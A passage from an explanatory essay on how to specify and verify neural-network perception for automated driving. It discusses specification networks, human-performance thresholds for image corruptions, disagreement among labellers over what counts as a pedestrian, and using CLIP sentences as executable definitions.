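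| Equivalence | signs, 16 × 16 | 105 and 105 | counterexample in every check |

One check of the class property on digits timed out after half an hour. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising. They showed that the method runs on existing tools, which was their aim.

The proofs for the traffic signs, the experiment's apparent success, are probably empty. A rule that applies only when g outputs "yes" holds trivially if g never does. In the version published in the conference proceedings, Xie and colleagues say they believe the property was "vacuously true" because the specification network did not detect the class. In the extended version, they attribute the result to the low resolution of the images and don't mention this possibility.

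Their explanation is also plausible because the class property has no precondition, so it covers every array of 256 numbers, including static. If g had output "yes" for any of these arrays, f would have had to give each of those arrays the matching label, and two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so perfectly on static.

The specification language allows an empty proof, but engineers can test for one. They can use the verifier to check whether any picture makes g output "yes", and they can count how many labelled photographs of stop signs g recognises. The second test is more informative, since a g that responded only to static would pass the first.

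The stop-sign rule also gives only a sufficient condition for braking, so a car that brakes at every picture satisfies it. Adding the converse, that f may decelerate only when g detects a stop sign, would stop the car from braking for anything else, so it makes sense only for a network whose sole job is to recognise stop signs. For such a network, the two rules together require f to match g on every picture. The specification is then complete, but f counts as wrong wherever it recognises a sign that g has missed.

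### What agreement between two networks proves

Suppose g does recognise most stop signs and a verifier proves that f brakes whenever g detects one. Any sign that f misses must then be one that g also misses, so

share of signs that f misses ≤ share of signs that g misses.

This result is useful if somebody has tested g thoroughly. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references. A regulator could spend years testing one network on millions of photographs. Each manufacturer would then need only a proof that its own network brakes whenever the reference detects a sign. The regulator's evidence about missed signs would then also apply to the manufacturer's network, for the kinds of roads in the photographs.

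The proof doesn't cover signs that g misses. Suppose f and g each miss 1% of stop signs. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1 sign in 10,000. But if 0.8% of signs are covered in snow and neither network recognises those, they both miss at least 80 in 10,000. The verifier can't detect these shared errors, because the rule applies only to pictures for which g outputs "yes".

To avoid such shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. This is sensible, but two data sets can still have the same gap if, for example, both teams took their photographs in summer. If the reference network were published, manufacturers would also be tempted to train their own networks on its answers, which would make the proof easier to obtain but copy the reference's mistakes.

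Disagreement between f and g is more informative than agreement, because if the picture has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can look at the picture and say which. The verifier thus finds the few pictures worth showing to a person. This only works if the pictures are recognizable. When Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from the confidence property, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a digit in the original data. With the autoencoder, the two counterexamples they show are much closer to digits.

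Proving that the second network, g, is correct would require a specification that relies on another judge. If that judge is a third network, the same problem arises for it, so at some point the standard has to come from people.

### If a human can see it

Hu, Salay and colleagues write in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that concepts like "pedestrian" are hard to specify because people don't agree on a definition. They doubt that engineers can write full requirements for a perception system, and propose a minimal requirement that a change to an image should not affect the detector's answer if it would not affect what a person sees in the image.

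In this first version, a formula that predicts which changes people can see was used in place of human judges. The formula rated random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible in one street photograph. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, mistake a road sign for a traffic light. It also made the detector find a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. The requirement counts this improvement as a failure too, because it tests only whether the output stays the same.

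*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured, by asking people directly, how far one can degrade a photograph before they stop recognising a car in it.

1. They chose eight changes that could be dangerous on a road, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness.
2. They measured the size of each change on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale uses a published estimate of how much visual information survives from the original photograph, where 0 means no visible harm and 1 means that nothing survives. Pixel differences would not have worked, since brightening a dark photograph helps people while brightening a pale one hinders them.
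3. About 2,000 people recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged every image. No one saw both the original and an altered version of the same photograph.
4. For each kind of change, a statistical test found the size at which people's accuracy began to drop. A second threshold marked where their answers began to differ from those for the original photographs.

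A network meets the accuracy requirement if it is at least as accurate on images with alterations below the first threshold as on the originals. It meets the consistency requirement if alterations below the second threshold change its labels no more often than very slight alterations do. The table shows some of the accuracy thresholds. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, and CIFAR-10 of very small ones that already look blurred.

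| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

These changes are far larger than the tiny ones that local robustness covers, and the limits come from human judgments rather than from the verification tools. The limits apply only to the task and the kind of image that people were tested on, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment for pedestrians, and perhaps for each type of camera. Repeating it would take little time. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 judgments on altered images, which took about 1,000 seconds of viewing. They estimate that labelling a typical training set takes 600,000 seconds.

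None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. On noisy images, the accuracy of a standard network called ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0061. The network would have passed only if

drop + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0,

and here the left-hand side is about 0.0145. With the same standard error, a network whose accuracy had not dropped at all would have failed as well. Some networks did have a real problem, though. The accuracy of one fell by 8 percentage points when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images changed.

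Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. They plotted accuracy against the size of the change for people and for each network, and scored the network by how far its curve fell below the human one:

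score = 1 − (average shortfall) / (average human accuracy).

A score of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. If people averaged 80% over the whole range and a network fell short of them by an average of 12 percentage points, its score would be 0.85. No network matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the full range, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels of change. The networks differed widely in architecture and training, so a specification network with a different architecture from the detector's may still be less robust than a person.

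### What the human standard leaves out

The requirement compares a network's performance on changed photographs only with its own performance on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network labels one photograph in three correctly and passes because it does equally well after the brightness changes. As with other invariances, the requirement is useful only alongside correct labels for the original photographs, and people supply those labels too.

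The requirement also covers only changes that a program can apply to an existing photograph. Hu and colleagues note that they cannot express a change of clothes this way. Such a requirement can extend the label of one photographed pedestrian to foggy, dark and blurred versions of that photograph, but not to a different person in a different posture.

A specification that relies on human judges would cover every image only if the judges were asked about every image. For example, it could define an image as showing a pedestrian if at least three of five people who see it for a fifth of a second say that it does. This rule needs no formula for the class, and it gives any array of pixels one label once the five people have answered. But a verifier cannot search for images on which a network and the five people disagree, because it has no formula for the people's answers. Developers can test a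 network against the rule on as many images as they can pay people to label, but they cannot prove that the network meets it on all images.

The result would also depend on how people viewed the pictures. Hu and colleagues showed participants each picture for a fifth of a second to make the comparison with networks fair, whereas the people who had labelled the original photographs could take as long as they liked. A driver sees a moving scene for several seconds. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes two of the other measures railway engineers use, the rate at which a human operator makes errors and the distance at which a driver detects an obstacle. A specification could similarly require a car to detect a person at least as far away as an attentive driver does.

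### Whether the judges agree

People can disagree about whether an image shows a pedestrian because they can't see well enough or because they mean different things by "pedestrian". Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat these as separate problems. Better light or a closer view helps people see, but differences in meaning call for a clearer definition. Czarnecki and Salay suggest using the rate of disagreement among labellers to measure how unclear the current definition is.

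Their own definition counts anyone "within a road" as a pedestrian, except for riders and the occupants of vehicles. It settles several cases at once. A driver behind a windscreen and a cyclist are not pedestrians, and neither is a statue, because a statue is not a person. The woman killed in Tempe was pushing her bicycle, so she was one. Other cases remain open:

- Someone in a motorised wheelchair is a vehicle occupant if the wheelchair counts as a vehicle.
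- A passenger climbing out of a taxi has one foot on the road and one in the car.
- A child on the pavement is not within the road, unless "road" includes the pavement.
- A reflection in a shop window shows a real person, who may be standing somewhere else.

Makers of pedestrian data sets sometimes leave such cases out of the scoring. The Caltech pedestrian data set uses the label "person?" for figures that labellers could not confidently identify, and these do not affect a detector's score. nuScenes, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars, labels wheelchair users separately, and its standard detection test does not count them as pedestrians. Leaving these cases out keeps them from affecting the scores, but self-driving cars will still encounter wheelchair users on the road.

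Taking a majority vote doesn't remove disagreement between judges. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain figure a pedestrian. A randomly chosen panel of five then has an 84% chance of voting "yes", so two such panels would reach different verdicts about 27% of the time. Larger panels would be more consistent, but if opinion is evenly split, a panel of any size decides by chance. A specification that defers to a panel therefore has to identify the panel, or the correct label for the same image could change from one panel to another.

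A complete definition over pixels would have to give a fixed answer for every image, including those on which the judges are evenly split. A specification that defers to judges can instead require a label only when, say, 95% of them agree. Such a specification is partial, and it leaves the network's output unconstrained where people have no settled view. Engineers might still want a rule for those cases, such as braking whenever a tenth of the judges say "pedestrian", but they would choose it for safety, whichever judges are right about the word.

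Human judges can also supply response times along with their labels. In *Guiding Machine Perception with Psychophysics*, Dulay, Poltoratski and colleagues (2022) asked people whether two handwritten characters were the same and recorded how long they took to answer. They trained networks with heavier penalties for mistakes on characters that people had judged quickly. Across their experiments, training that used human measurements raised accuracy by 1.1% on average. A specification could likewise require fewer mistakes on images that people find easy.

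### Definitions that a trained model reads

A labeller can use Czarnecki and Salay's one-sentence definition to sort photographs because the labeller already knows what a person and a road look like. Some trained models can use sentences in a similar way. Shen and colleagues included one such model in their study, CLIP, which had learned from a large collection of captioned pictures. CLIP turns each picture and each sentence into a list of numbers, all of the same length, and training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. To make a classifier, Shen and colleagues wrote "a picture of" followed by the name of each class. The classifier chooses the class whose sentence has the list closest to the picture's list.

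A developer could give CLIP the phrases "a picture of a pedestrian" and "a picture of an empty street" and would have a pedestrian classifier without training anything. Most of the definition is in CLIP's weights, which were learned before anyone wrote the phrases, although the phrases alone seem to be a short, readable definition that a computer can run. The lower limit on the length of an exact definition falls as the program that evaluates definitions gets longer, and here that program includes all of CLIP's weights. The version that Shen and colleagues used has about 150 million of them, or 600 megabytes at four bytes each, so the limit doesn't rule out a 25-character phrase.

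The same sentence can define different classes in different models, or in two versions of one model. A formal specification needs exact semantics, so it would have to name a particular model and fix its weights. The sentence and the model together are then a specification network, and like any other, it needs evidence that it is right. Unlike with other specification networks, engineers can change what this one detects by editing a sentence, and a road safety expert can read the sentence and object to it.

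An expert can approve the wording of a definition without knowing which images the model will match to it. Researchers have found that CLIP and similar models often handle negation badly, which matters for a definition that says "neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". Checking the model would require showing it images of cyclists, passengers and people pushing bicycles, and comparing its answers with those of people who had read the same definition. A proof is out of reach for now, since the largest specification network that Xie and colleagues used had 105 hidden neurons, far fewer than CLIP has.

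For developers who trust such a model, the argument's conclusion is partly true. They can get a pedestrian classifier by writing a sentence and running the model, without collecting human labels. If the model is too slow for a car, they can have it label a million street photographs and train a smaller network on those labels, much as the designers of ACAS Xu trained theirs on a table. The smaller network would learn to classify pedestrians as the model does, including any mistakes it makes.
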